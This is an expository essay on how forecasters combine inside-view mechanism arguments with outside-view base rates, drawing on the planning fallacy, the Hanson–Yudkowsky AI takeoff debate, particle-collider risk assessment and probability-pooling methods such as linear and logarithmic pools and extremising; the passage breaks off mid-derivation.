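# Combining mechanism arguments with base rates when neither can be trusted alone

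## Mechanism arguments, base rates and how each can fail

Forecasters can estimate the probability of a future event in two broad ways. A mechanism argument, or inside view, is based on the event's causes and parts, such as the steps in a project, the physics of a chip, or the route by which a virus might leave a laboratory. A base rate, or outside view, leaves out most of that detail and is based on how often the outcome occurred in a set of similar past cases, called the reference class. For new technologies and rare disasters, nobody understands the mechanism well and there are few past cases, so the two estimates can differ by a factor of ten or more. Statisticians and forecasters have proposed several ways to combine them into one probability, and the choice of method can change the result a lot.

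The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, traced the distinction to an embarrassing experience of his own. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a high-school textbook on judgement and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year, when they had an outline and a couple of chapters, he asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how other teams had fared from the same point. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that he could not think of any that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He rated their own team as slightly below average. The team carried on anyway, and the book was finished eight years later but never used.

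The guesses of around two years were the inside view. The members extrapolated from the number of chapters they planned and the time the first two had taken. Fox's answer was the outside view, with the other curriculum teams as its reference class. Before Kahneman asked him about those teams, Fox had also guessed about two years, so he had not connected what he knew about them with his own forecast. Kahneman treats the figure from the class as a "baseline prediction", an anchor to adjust once you know something about the particular case. He also calls the close match between Fox's range and the actual eight years "surely a fluke", which seems right because the class was a few teams recalled from memory.

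Better evidence comes from experiments on the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect one's own project to go faster than similar projects have gone. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, recounts two of them. In the first, people who described exactly where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only named a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before, so the extra detail made the forecast worse. In the second, Japanese students expected to finish essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. When asked about earlier essays, they correctly said they had finished those one day before the deadline too. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, attribute this sort of optimism to anchoring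 on plans and scenarios, and to a habit of treating every problem as unique.

The meaning of "outside view" has since broadened. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) listed methods he had heard people call an outside view, including extending a trend line, deferring to experts and distrusting any conclusion that sounds like science fiction. One model of AI timelines appeared both on that list and on his list of inside views. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class, and he complained that the rest benefited from a reputation they had not earned. A reviewer of the post replied that misuse is a poor reason to drop a useful concept. That may be right, but the experiments on planning support only the narrow sense of the term, a frequency counted in a specified reference class.

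### How a base rate fails

Yudkowsky compares the homework and shopping cases to drawing balls from one barrel, because the past cases resemble the new one about as closely as they resemble each other, and much the same causes produced all of them. A base rate is less reliable when these conditions don't hold.

Sometimes there are no close cases. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, imagine a life insurer who wants the probability that a customer, Alice, dies within a year. Nobody else is identical to Alice in every respect, so the insurer has to include people who differ from her, and each choice about which differences to allow gives a different mortality rate. The insurer at least has thousands of records, whereas nobody has ever seen an AGI takeoff (a rapid rise in AI ability once machines can do almost any cognitive task that people can). Kokotajlo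 quotes someone who argued that, for this reason, any attempt to understand a takeoff must use the outside view. Kokotajlo thought this was exactly backwards. A base rate would need a long record of past takeoffs to be useful.

A case can also belong to several reference classes with different base rates. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and Roth and Tolbert illustrate it with a rodeo that 1,000 people attended and 10 paid for. Ten of the 1,000 were boy scouts, of whom 9 paid, and three were Canadians, of whom 2 paid. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The probability that he did not pay is 99% if he is classed with the whole crowd, 10% with the scouts and 33% with the Canadians. (These exact counts imply that Alfred paid, because 9 paying scouts and 2 paying Canadians add up to one more than the 10 who paid, so one payer must be both. If 11 people had paid, the counts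 would not settle the question.) Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of the problem arise for people who take a probability to be a degree of belief, as well as for those who define it as a frequency.

In live disputes, choosing a reference class turns into what Yudkowsky calls "reference class tennis". One commenter put the idea of self-improving AI in the class of beliefs that a new world is coming, which he said had a 0% success rate. The economist Robin Hanson put it in a class of four jumps in the growth rate (animal brains, humans, farming, industry) and expected a fifth. Yudkowsky said that, if he had to play, he would choose the origin of life and the arrival of human design, and conclude that forecasts of more of the same end up far too conservative. Counting past cases cannot settle which class is right, because each choice already depends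 on a view about causes.

A base rate can also be sound until the cause behind it changes. Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power per chip, depended on human engineers working at human speed. In 2008, Yudkowsky did not object to extending the curve to 2015, but he thought it a mistake to extend it past the point where much faster minds design the chips. *You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class* (2025) applies the same objection to career planning, on the grounds that past rates of individual achievement are a poor guide when AI models can draft a paper or prove a lemma in an afternoon. The objection is often fair, but it is rarely enough to determine how far to adjust the estimate.

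### How a mechanism argument fails

The textbook team left steps out. Kahneman lists divorces, illnesses and trouble coordinating with bureaucracies. Nobody could have put these particular events in the plan, but something of the kind was very likely to happen. If a project has ten independent steps, each with a 95% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all ten do is only about 60%. Real projects have more steps than their planners list, so omissions mostly make project forecasts too optimistic. For disasters, the estimated risk is too high if it leaves out a step that the accident needs, and too low if it overlooks a second route to the same accident.

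A single bad input can also make the whole calculation wrong. Kahneman's team estimated its pace from the first two chapters, which were easier than the later ones and were written when enthusiasm was probably at its peak. When an argument multiplies probabilities, a factor that is ten times too high makes the product ten times too high, however careful the rest of the work is.

Motives can also bias either kind of argument. Someone who already favours a conclusion can get most of the way there, perhaps without noticing, by choosing the favourable end of each input's plausible range. Four inputs of 50% multiply to about 6%, while four of 90% multiply to about 66%. Hanson suspected that people cling to inside views partly because doing so shows off their inside knowledge. Yudkowsky made a similar charge about outside views, that people look for a reference class to fit a conclusion they have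 already reached. Both charges seem to me to describe a real temptation, but you can't use either to determine who is right in a given case.

### When neither can be trusted

Hanson and Yudkowsky had the fullest debate about what to do when both approaches are weak. They disagreed about whether a single hand-coded AI might suddenly and without warning go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. *Friendliness Factors* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008) and the posts that followed it traced much of the gap to a difference in method.

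Yudkowsky sorted problems by what is known about their causes. When every part is precisely predictable, as with the path of a moon rocket, he recommended calculating the result. When a problem is one of many with similar causes, he said to use the base rate and not argue that this time is different. For new kinds of problems, he allowed only a "weak inside view", which means reasoning about causes to draw loose qualitative conclusions where the support is lopsided. For example, he argued that technological progress ought to speed up if minds running a million times faster did the work of human engineers, but he declined to say by how much.

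Hanson thought that new mechanisms are far too easy to invent. He advised testing concepts on familiar matters, where evidence is plentiful, and applying only those that pass to remote ones: "Far is just the wrong place to try new things." For example, an astronomer who explains the great voids in space by a new kind of matter should first look for that matter, or try to make it, nearby. For AI, Hanson relied on concepts that economists had already used to understand growth, and he objected that Yudkowsky's concepts were largely his own and had not been used on other problems.

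Yudkowsky asked how anyone could have foreseen human intelligence using only concepts tested before humans existed. Hanson granted that some observers in that position might not have done a decent job. He also gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that his own series of growth jumps would not continue roughly as before, a large discount on a base rate of four cases. Yudkowsky could not think of a historical case in which a surface trend and a weak inside view had clashed, so his method had no track record either. In a later exchange, Hanson described the two views as ends of a continuum and said the real issue was how well grounded the concepts are.

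Hanson guessed that emulations of human brains would arrive before directly programmed AI, and Yudkowsky favoured the programmed kind. The leading systems of 2026 match neither forecast, because developers train them on data. Hanson's rule is more practical for someone who needs a probability, because it produces one. A weak inside view gives only a direction, which may be a reason to move a base rate up or down but cannot be averaged with it.

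Luke Muehlhauser (2013), in *Model Combination and Adjustment*, suggested that forecasters combine several reference classes, weighted by relevance, instead of looking for the one right class, and only then adjust for anything they know about the mechanism. His example is choosing a restaurant in an unfamiliar city. Online reviews, a friend's opinion and your own liking for Asian food each give an outside view, and together they point to a Thai restaurant. If you are then given a fruit that makes sour things taste sweet for an hour, no reference class of dinners covers your situation, but the chemistry is well understood, so you change the forecast.

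Weighting several reference classes makes reference class tennis less contentious, since forecasters don't have to agree on a single class. But the weights are still a matter of judgement, and a forecaster who sees each class's answer before weighting it can steer the result. A commenter cited 2011 work by Monteith and colleagues in support of combining. Standard Bayesian model averaging weights each model by the probability that it is the correct one, which assumes that exactly one of them is. In their tests, a version that weighted combinations of models did better.

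Muehlhauser's main example in favor of the inside view was the end of rising processor clock speeds. The trend had survived several changes of hardware over several decades, so the outside view was that it would survive the next. Someone who looked at the physics could see that energy use per computation was not falling as fast as speed was rising, and could expect heat to become a problem around 2005. The trend broke in 2004. One commenter suspected hindsight and asked whether anybody had predicted this. Another, a software developer, remembered it as obvious in his circles. A researcher working for Muehlhauser then found in the semiconductor industry's roadmaps that engineers had identified the physical obstacles well ahead, with quite accurate dates, and had warned that progress might stall between 2003 and 2005. He found nobody who had predicted that it would stall. The roadmaps of 2001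 to 2005 still projected clock speeds that proved much too high, although their compilers described these figures as targets. The engineers understood the mechanism, but to make a forecast they also needed the probability that somebody would find a way around the obstacles, which they didn't have.

### One example, and how to score it

Suppose we want to estimate the probability that a new technology will cause a serious accident within ten years. One in fifty comparable technologies did, so the base rate is 2%. A mechanism argument has two steps, with probabilities of 80% and 50%, which gives 40%.

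Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. A probability of 40% is odds of 2 to 3, and 2% is odds of 1 to 49. The two forecasts differ by a factor of 20 as probabilities and about 33 as odds. The difference in odds matters more here because, under Bayes' rule, evidence multiplies the odds. Someone who moves from 2% to 40% because of the mechanism argument is treating that argument as about 33 times more likely to turn up if the accident is coming than if it is not, and few arguments about poorly understood technologies are that strong.

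A forecaster is well calibrated if stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 40 of every 100 events given a 40% probability happen. Roth and Tolbert use a similar test to show why large numbers help. If two models disagree about many people, we can take the people to whom one model gives a higher probability than the other does, and count how many had the predicted outcome. That group has only one true frequency, so at most one model can be right about it. Across 100 technologies, forecasts of 2% and 40% would mean about 2 accidents and about 40, so a count would soon show which forecast was worse, but we can't run this test on a single technology.

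Scoring rules grade single forecasts, and lower scores are better in the forms given here. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 40% forecast of an accident that does not happen scores 0.16. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. A 2% forecast scores 3.9 if the accident happens, and a forecast of zero would score infinity. Under both rules, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe, but the logarithmic rule penalizes confident misses much more heavily. If such accidents happened 18% of the time, the 2% forecast would do better on average under the Brier score, and the 40% forecast would do better under the logarithmic score.

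Even if the mechanism argument's 40% forecast is exactly right, a single trial has a 60% chance of ending without an accident, and then the 2% forecast scores better under either rule.

There are three main kinds of method for combining the two numbers. Averaging, or pooling, takes a weighted mean of either the probabilities or the odds, and the result depends heavily on which is averaged. A hierarchical Bayesian model treats this technology's unknown accident rate as one draw from a distribution of rates across related technologies, so their records inform the estimate. In judgemental adjustment, a person starts from the 2% base rate and moves it, without a formula, as far as they think the mechanism argument justifies.

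## Averaging two probabilities in collider safety and rain forecasts

The easiest way to combine the 2% base rate with the 40% mechanism argument is to average them, commonly with a linear or logarithmic pool. The linear pool is a weighted arithmetic average of the probabilities, w × p1 + (1 − w) × p2, where w is the weight on the first forecast. With equal weights it gives 21%. The logarithmic pool is a weighted geometric average of the odds, which with equal weights is the square root of their product. The odds here are 1/49 and 2/3, so the pooled odds are about 0.117. Converting them to a probability with odds / (1 + odds) gives 10.4%. Two people who accept the same forecasts and trust them equally can therefore get answers that differ by a factor of two.

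The gap is much wider when one forecast is very small. If the base rate were 0.01% instead of 2%, the linear pool would fall only from 21% to 20.005%, while the logarithmic pool would fall to 0.8%. At a base rate of one in a million, the linear pool would still be 20%, and the logarithmic pool would be 0.08%. A forecast of exactly zero makes the logarithmic pool zero, whatever the other forecast is.

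Each pool also corresponds to one of the two scoring rules. A forecaster could choose between the 2% and 40% forecasts by tossing a coin. Under the Brier score, reporting 21% instead beats the coin toss's average score by 0.036 whether or not the accident happens, and no other number guarantees as large a gain. Under the logarithmic score, the number with the largest guaranteed gain is 10.4%, and the gain is 0.155. So anyone who cares about the difference between 1% and 0.01% has some reason to prefer the logarithmic pool.

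### When the argument itself may be wrong

The linear pool has a natural interpretation as doubt about an argument. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a safety report gives the probability of a disaster on the assumption that the report's own reasoning is sound. Write X for the disaster and A for the argument being sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

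The report supplies only P(X|A), the probability of X if its argument A holds. The formula is a linear pool, or weighted average, of that figure and the probability of X if the argument fails. The weight on the report's figure is the chance that its argument holds. In the running example, the mechanism argument gives a probability of 40%. Someone who thinks the argument has a 50% chance of being sound, and who would otherwise fall back on 2%, gets 21%.

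A careful report might put the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues assume a one in a thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The second term is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure. If the catastrophe happened, it would almost certainly be because the argument was flawed. The same correction would make almost no difference to a report that gave 10%. The first term can never exceed the report's figure, so when that figure is small enough, the second term is nearly the whole answer.

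One in a thousand may be too low an estimate of the chance that the report is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that the top ones do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff, who have strong reason to be careful, get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, and a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors in roughly 11% of their statistical results. These base rates come from related classes rather than from counts of failed risk assessments, and, as usual, it is hard to tell which class fits.

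Ord and colleagues also divide the ways an argument can fail into theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was a failure of theory, because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics but left the decay of lithium-7 out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. A calculation failure led to the loss of a spacecraft at Mars in 1999, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric. If the three kinds of failure were independent, you could multiply the chances of avoiding each to get the chance of avoiding all three. Kelvin's case suggests they aren't, since the gap in the theory produced the gap in his model.

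The test case was particle physics. Some people feared that colliders might create a black hole, trigger vacuum decay, or produce "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert ordinary nuclei into more of the same. The main reply was that cosmic rays have caused collisions at much higher energies for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. For the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States, physicists used this argument to derive an upper bound of two in a billion per year on the strangelet risk. The derivation had around 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far above the risk the physicists were trying to bound.

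The argument did have a flaw. In 2005, after the collider had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be alive to observe its destruction. They corrected for this and obtained an even lower bound on the risk, below one in a trillion per year. The episode shows, as Ord and colleagues argue, that expert safety arguments can fail unnoticed. It also shows that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion, and that P(X|not A) may be tiny.

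Ord and colleagues assessed the Large Hadron Collider at CERN by working backwards from an acceptable risk. If society would tolerate an expected 1,000 deaths, and a disaster would kill all 6.5 billion people then alive, the probability of disaster must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety case had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the probability of disaster given such a flaw, P(X|not A), would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument, and concluded that the existing safety report should not be the final word.

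The conclusion depends on P(X|not A), the input with the least evidence behind it. Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea what value it should take. For a familiar hazard, the obvious candidate is to ignore the argument and use the base rate, the rate at which comparable activities caused harm. This isn't quite right, because the base rate also covers activities that had a sound safety argument. Only a few colliders have run, all without harm, and that record is compatible with a risk of zero or of 1%. P(X|not A) also depends on the kind of flaw in the argument. Finding a sign error would hardly change anyone's opinion of black holes, but finding that general relativity fails at small scales might. P(X|not A) is an average over all such flaws, so estimating it requires some view of the mechanism.

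Ord and colleagues answer the objection that extra uncertainty might just as well lower the risk. It can, but when the estimated risk is one in a billion, almost any alternative estimate is higher. Another objection is that no safety argument could be good enough, because some doubt always remains. They reply that independent arguments help, because the disaster then requires all of them to fail. They praise a 2008 analysis by Giddings and Mangano for using several arguments in this way. Giddings and Mangano argued that black holes would evaporate, that they would shed their charge only if they also evaporated, and that even stable neutral ones would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can see. How much this helps depends on how independent the arguments are. Two arguments that each fail one time in a thousand fail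 together one time in a million if they are independent, but at least one time in 10,000 if both rely on a premise that has a one in 10,000 chance of being false.

A third objection is that the formula would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that doing so is harmless. Ord and colleagues say that, without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. This seems right, though it again relies on mechanism arguments to decide which risks count.

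They also apply the formula to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should take reports at face value. The estimate is then 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million, still a hundred times the report's figure. A logarithmic pool with the same weights would give about two in a billion. Running the collider could not plausibly show which estimate was better, because an uneventful run is very likely under all of them.

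### Averages of calibrated forecasts

Rain is a better test because forecasts can be checked every day, which builds a long record. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that if two or more calibrated forecasts differ, any average that gives each of them some weight (a linear pool) is uncalibrated. The averaged probabilities are too close to the overall frequency of the event.

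In a town where it rains on 30% of days, one forecaster says 30% every morning, which is the base rate and is calibrated. Another studies pressure maps, says 70% on a third of the days and 10% on the rest, and is also calibrated. The equally weighted average of their forecasts is 50% on days when the map-reader says 70%, and 20% on the others. But it rains on 70% of the days with a 50% forecast and only 10% of the days with a 20% forecast. The first forecaster knows nothing that the map-reader doesn't, so averaging only pulls the map-reader's calibrated forecasts toward the base rate. The logarithmic pool has the same fault here, with forecasts of 50% and 18%.

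Ranjan and Gneiting propose averaging the probabilities first and then correcting the average. They pass it through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, usually an S-shaped curve, with two parameters that they fit to past forecasts and outcomes. If both parameters are 1, the curve is a straight line and the average stays the same. If both are 2, an average of 21% becomes 11% and an average of 79% becomes 89%. Unequal parameters allow a lopsided correction, which the town above would need because its 50% has to become 70%. They tested this on real rain forecasts, combining statistical forecasts with those of the US National Weather Service, and the corrected average did better than the plain one.

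*Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) extended the beta method from single probabilities to whole probability distributions. As *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) notes, the method is still less widely used than plain averaging (the linear pool), and forecasters have to estimate its parameters from training data. A weather service can use thousands of past days for this, but no such data exist for a technology that has never caused an accident.

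The theorem shows the direction of the error, and *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) describes its size. When the individual forecasts are calibrated, the pool's underconfidence is proportional to their average disagreement. The average of a base rate and a mechanism argument that differ by a factor of 20 would therefore seem to need a large correction. Quantile averaging, which averages the values that forecasters give at each probability level, is less underconfident but also not calibrated.

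Sharpening the average would help if both forecasts were calibrated. But the textbook team that guessed two years for an eight-year project was badly overconfident, and so are many people who reason from a plan. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, cites a 2004 result by Hora that linear pooling can improve calibration when the individual forecasts are overconfident, because averaging makes the combined forecast less confident. A mechanism argument with no track record seems at least as likely to be overconfident as calibrated, so a forecaster shouldn't sharpen the average automatically.

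### Pushing the pooled odds outward

Research on groups of human forecasters has mostly favoured sharpening. In *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity*, Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) explain that averages tend to be too close to 50% because forecasters hold different information. The online essay *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example in which two experts start from 50%, collect independent evidence, and each arrive at 25%. Each has found evidence that cuts the odds by a factor of three. Someone with both pieces of evidence would cut the odds by a factor of nine and say 10%, whereas any average of the two forecasts is 25%.

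The usual correction, called extremising, raises the pooled odds to a power greater than one, which pushes the probability towards 0 or 1. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) derived a one-parameter pooling formula of this kind. It did better than several widely used methods on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts. According to Jaime Sevilla, in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, the best power in those data was between about 1.2 and 3.9. He worried that a power chosen in hindsight may not suit the next set of questions.

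In the accident example, a power of 1.5 turns the logarithmic pool's 10.4% into 3.8%, and a power of 2 turns it into 1.3%, which is below the base rate. The second result is odd because the only evidence besides the base rate was an argument that an accident is fairly likely, yet including that argument lowered the forecast.

Raising the odds to a power pushes the forecast away from 50%, but nobody in this example started at 50%. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) defines extremising as a move away from the probability that everyone held before looking at their own evidence. In Phoenix, Arizona, it rains on about 10% of days, so by this definition a 40% forecast of rain there is more extreme than a 30% one, although it is closer to 50%. Similarly, in the essay's example, if the two experts had started from 10% and each moved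 up to 25%, the right combined answer would be 50%. With the accident forecasts, applying a power of 1.5 to the movement away from 2% gives 22%, while applying it to the movement away from 50% gives 3.8%.

With a power of 2, moving the average away from 2% brings it back to 40%, which undoes the averaging. That is correct if the mechanism forecaster had already accounted for the base rate, because averaging the 40% with 2% would then count the base rate twice. If the forecaster only multiplied the probabilities of two steps without checking the record, the base rate is separate evidence and deserves some weight. So it is worth asking how the forecaster got the 40% before combining it with the base rate.

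Lichtendahl and colleagues also show when not to extremise. Suppose everyone begins with a 10% estimate of the default rate on some kind of loan, and holds it about as firmly as ten past loans would justify. Two analysts each check ten further loans and find five defaults, so each reports 30%. The combined evidence supports 37% if they checked different loans, but only 30% if they checked the same ten, in which case extremising the average would be a mistake. With enough shared information, the best combined forecast can be *less* extreme than the average. The researchers fitted formulas of this kind to a great many machine-learning forecasts of mortgage defaults and defective used cars, and found the formulas more accurate than existing methods.

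Without such data, theory offers a rough guide. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021), by Neyman and Roughgarden, assumes that each further expert's information adds less than the one before. Under that assumption, averaging the forecasts and then multiplying the average's distance from the prior by a constant factor has a much better worst-case guarantee than averaging alone. The factor approaches the square root of 3, about 1.73, as the number of experts grows. Sevilla applied this factor to log odds, which goes slightly beyond their proof, and tested it on 899 yes/no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. All the pools below give more weight to recent forecasts, and lower scores are better.

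| Method | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| The same 36% for every question | 0.230 | 0.652 |
| Linear pool | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Linear pool, extremised with a fitted power of 1.60 | 0.112 | 0.355 |
| Logarithmic pool, extremised with a fitted power of 1.55 | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Logarithmic pool, moved away from 50% by the theoretical factor | 0.111 | 0.351 |
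| Logarithmic pool, moved away from 36% by the theoretical factor | 0.106 | 0.340 |

The best method pushed forecasts away from 36%, the share of these questions that resolved as yes. Sevilla says this is in a sense cheating, since nobody could have known the exact share beforehand, though he found that it had been fairly steady over time. The result is still some evidence that the base rate is the right place to push from. The fitted powers also relied on hindsight, but the theoretical factor matched them without it.

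### For and against the geometric mean of odds

The logarithmic pool's advantage over the linear pool on the Metaculus questions seems to come mostly from its more extreme probabilities. Before any extremising, its logarithmic score was better by 0.022, and its supporters often cite results like this. When Sevilla extremised both pools, the gap shrank to 0.005.

A more theoretical argument for the logarithmic pool is that, if everyone agrees a piece of news doubles the odds of an accident, you get the same answer whether you pool before or after doubling them. In the running example, that answer is 19%, while the linear pool gives 35% if you pool first and 31% if you update first. A good reply is that news usually also shows which source is better informed, so the weights should change too. If you multiply each source's weight by the probability it gave to the news, the linear pool also gives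 the same answer in either order.

One can also argue that extreme forecasts tend to come from people who know more. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* simulated experts who watch the same story unfold and stop watching at different times. Those who stopped later knew more and were usually closer to 0 or 1, and averaging the log odds did better than averaging the probabilities. The essay itself gives a counterexample in which someone who knows nothing about a coin gives any particular sequence of 20 tosses a probability of about one in a million. Someone who gives one sequence 10% must have learned something remarkable, yet the ignorant forecast has the more extreme odds. A very low base rate can likewise be low only because nobody has looked into the case at hand.

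The essay's main objection is that logarithmic pooling, applied to one event at a time, can break the rules of probability. Suppose exactly one of the events A, B and C must happen, and three experts each give 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean of the odds comes to 32.5% for each event, and these add up to 97.5%. Rescaling them to 100% makes the forecast for A depend on whether anyone also asked about B and C. The linear pool gives each event one third, so it needs no rescaling.

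The essay also points out that log odds have no limits, so a single careless source can move an average of log odds by any amount, while in a linear pool no source can move the result by more than its weight. This protects the linear pool from a source whose probability is far too low, but not from one that greatly overestimates the chance of a rare event. As another commenter noted, if nine people put your chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and a tenth says one in ten, the linear pool gives about one in 100, which would make buying tickets look like a good bet.

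For the problem here, a lot depends on why the two numbers differ. If several well-informed people have each weighed all the evidence and ended up at different places, the logarithmic pool is a sensible default. If the choice is between a mechanism argument that is either sound or broken and a base rate to fall back on when it is broken, the formula from the collider debate applies, and that is a linear pool. Disputes about new technologies look more like this second situation to me, although people do sometimes present a fallible argument as if they had weighed everything. (The logarithmic pool also has a role inside models, in Bayesian melding, which merges a direct estimate of some quantity with the one that the model's inputs imply.)

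### Weights and shared errors

So far the weights have been equal, mostly for convenience. In Sevilla's data, giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the logarithmic pool's score from 0.410 to 0.370, a bigger gain than switching from the linear pool to the logarithmic one. So it may be better to spend less time choosing the pool and more time choosing the weights.

Suppose that two sources estimate the same quantity, for instance the log odds of an accident, and that neither is biased. Their errors have standard deviations s1 and s2 and correlation r. If source 1 gets weight w, the variance of the combined error is

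w²·s1² + (1 − w)²·s2² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s1·s2.

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight on source 1:

w = (s2² − r·s1·s2) / (s1² + s2² − 2r·s1·s2).

Suppose one source has s1 = 1 and a weaker one has s2 = 2. If their errors are independent, the better source should get a weight of 0.8, and the combined error has a standard deviation of 0.89, slightly below the 1 from the better source alone. If the correlation is 0.5, the better source should get a weight of exactly 1, and the weaker source adds nothing. At higher correlations, the weaker source should get a negative weight, because it is then useful mainly for estimating the shared error and subtracting it. Hardly anyone knows the correlation well enough to rely on a negative weight.

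Equal weights do worse than the better source alone in both cases, with standard deviations of 1.12 and 1.32. Even so, Lichtendahl and colleagues quote a 1993 judgement by Winkler and Poses that simple averages seem to work at least as well as "fancier combining methods". Simple averages probably do well because equal weights are nearly right when the sources are about equally good, and because estimating weights adds error.

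Shared errors are also why averaging his team's guesses wouldn't have helped Kahneman, since everyone was extrapolating from the same two chapters. Fox's recollection of other teams was valuable because its errors had a different source. But base rates aren't always independent of the mechanism argument. When the same person builds the argument and chooses the reference class, one mistaken view of what the technology resembles can distort both estimates, so their agreement may add little evidence.

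### One true model, or a mixture

With enough past cases, the weights could be estimated from the data, and Bayesian model averaging is the standard method. It starts with a prior probability for each model on a list, multiplies each prior by how well the model predicted the data, and uses the results as weights to average the models' forecasts. This is a linear pool, and it is optimal if exactly one model on the list generated the data.

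The weights become lopsided very quickly. In *Turning Bayesian Model Averaging Into Bayesian Model Combination*, Monteith, Carroll and colleagues (2011) consider two models that sort cases into categories, one right 95 times out of 100 and the other 94. Under the usual assumptions about noise, the first gets 17 times the weight of the second. The weights reflect only how likely each model is to be the true one of the two, and a single extra hit would not normally make one forecaster 17 times as credible as another.

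Minka's *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination* (2002) calls the method "soft model selection" and gives an example of how it can go wrong. Points on a page belong to a class if they lie inside at least two of three overlapping circles. Each circle is a model that predicts that every point inside it belongs to the class. An equal vote among the three is always right. Bayesian model averaging shifts all its weight to whichever circle is slightly more accurate, so its forecasts get worse as the data accumulate. Minka says that even a difference between error rates of 20% and 19.99% would eventually have this effect.

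His solution was to apply the same Bayesian method to mixtures of the models instead of to the models themselves, so that the data can favour the equal vote. Monteith and colleagues tested this on 50 data sets, training ten decision trees on each and averaging over 59,049 ways of weighting the trees' votes. This was right 83.9% of the time on average, compared with 81.6% for ordinary Bayesian model averaging and 82.4% for a single tree. About half of the difference between the two Bayesian methods comes from three data sets where ordinary averaging did very badly. The new method was also not clearly better than boosting, a popular non-Bayesian technique, which scored 83.6%. On a separate problem, built so that one model was correct, Bayesian model averaging had an error rate of 0.006, against 0.071 for a method that weighted its models equally.

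The collider formula avoids this trap because an argument is either sound or unsound, so the two cases cover every possibility. A forecaster falls into the trap by treating "the mechanism argument is right" and "the base rate is right" as the only options. Both may be wrong, or both may be partly right, as when an argument correctly identifies a danger but overlooks the precautions people will take.

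Statisticians with plenty of data now have alternatives to Bayesian model averaging. Vehtari (2017), in *Stacking, pseudo-BMA, and AIC type weights for combining Bayesian predictive distributions*, described Bayesian model averaging as challenging in theory and even more so in practice, and introduced a paper on other ways to set weights. One is stacking, which picks the weights whose combined forecast best predicts data the models have not seen. All of these methods need outcomes to learn from. If a technology has no relevant track record, the Bayesian weights stay where somebody set them at the start, and the result is a linear pool with those weights.

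## Adjusting a base rate by judgement in tournaments and sales forecasts

Without past outcomes, a forecaster has to set the weights in an average by judgement. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, proposed a more disciplined method, in which the forecaster starts from the base rate and moves towards an intuitive estimate only as far as the accuracy of such estimates justifies.

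Their example is a publisher who wants to predict the sales of a new book. The publisher picks a reference class, perhaps recent books on the same topic, and works out that they sold 4,000 copies on average. An expert who has read the manuscript guesses 12,000. The publisher then has to judge how well guesses of this kind predict sales. Kahneman and Tversky measure this by the correlation r between guesses and outcomes, which is 0 if the guesses are useless and 1 if they are perfect. The final forecast lies a fraction r of the way from the class average to the guess. With r = 0.6, it is

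4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800.

People need this correction because they tend to make predictions as extreme as their impressions. An editor who likes a manuscript more than 95% of the others she has read will probably predict sales in the top 5%. But sales also depend on things that no editor can see in a manuscript, so most books that make such a good impression will sell less well than that.

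Statisticians call this sort of correction shrinkage, because it pulls a noisy estimate towards a group average. The formula is the same as r × guess + (1 − r) × average, so it is a weighted average of the two numbers. To see why r is the right weight, suppose that guesses and outcomes have the same average and the same standard deviation s. If the publisher goes a fraction b of the way to the guess, the expected squared error is

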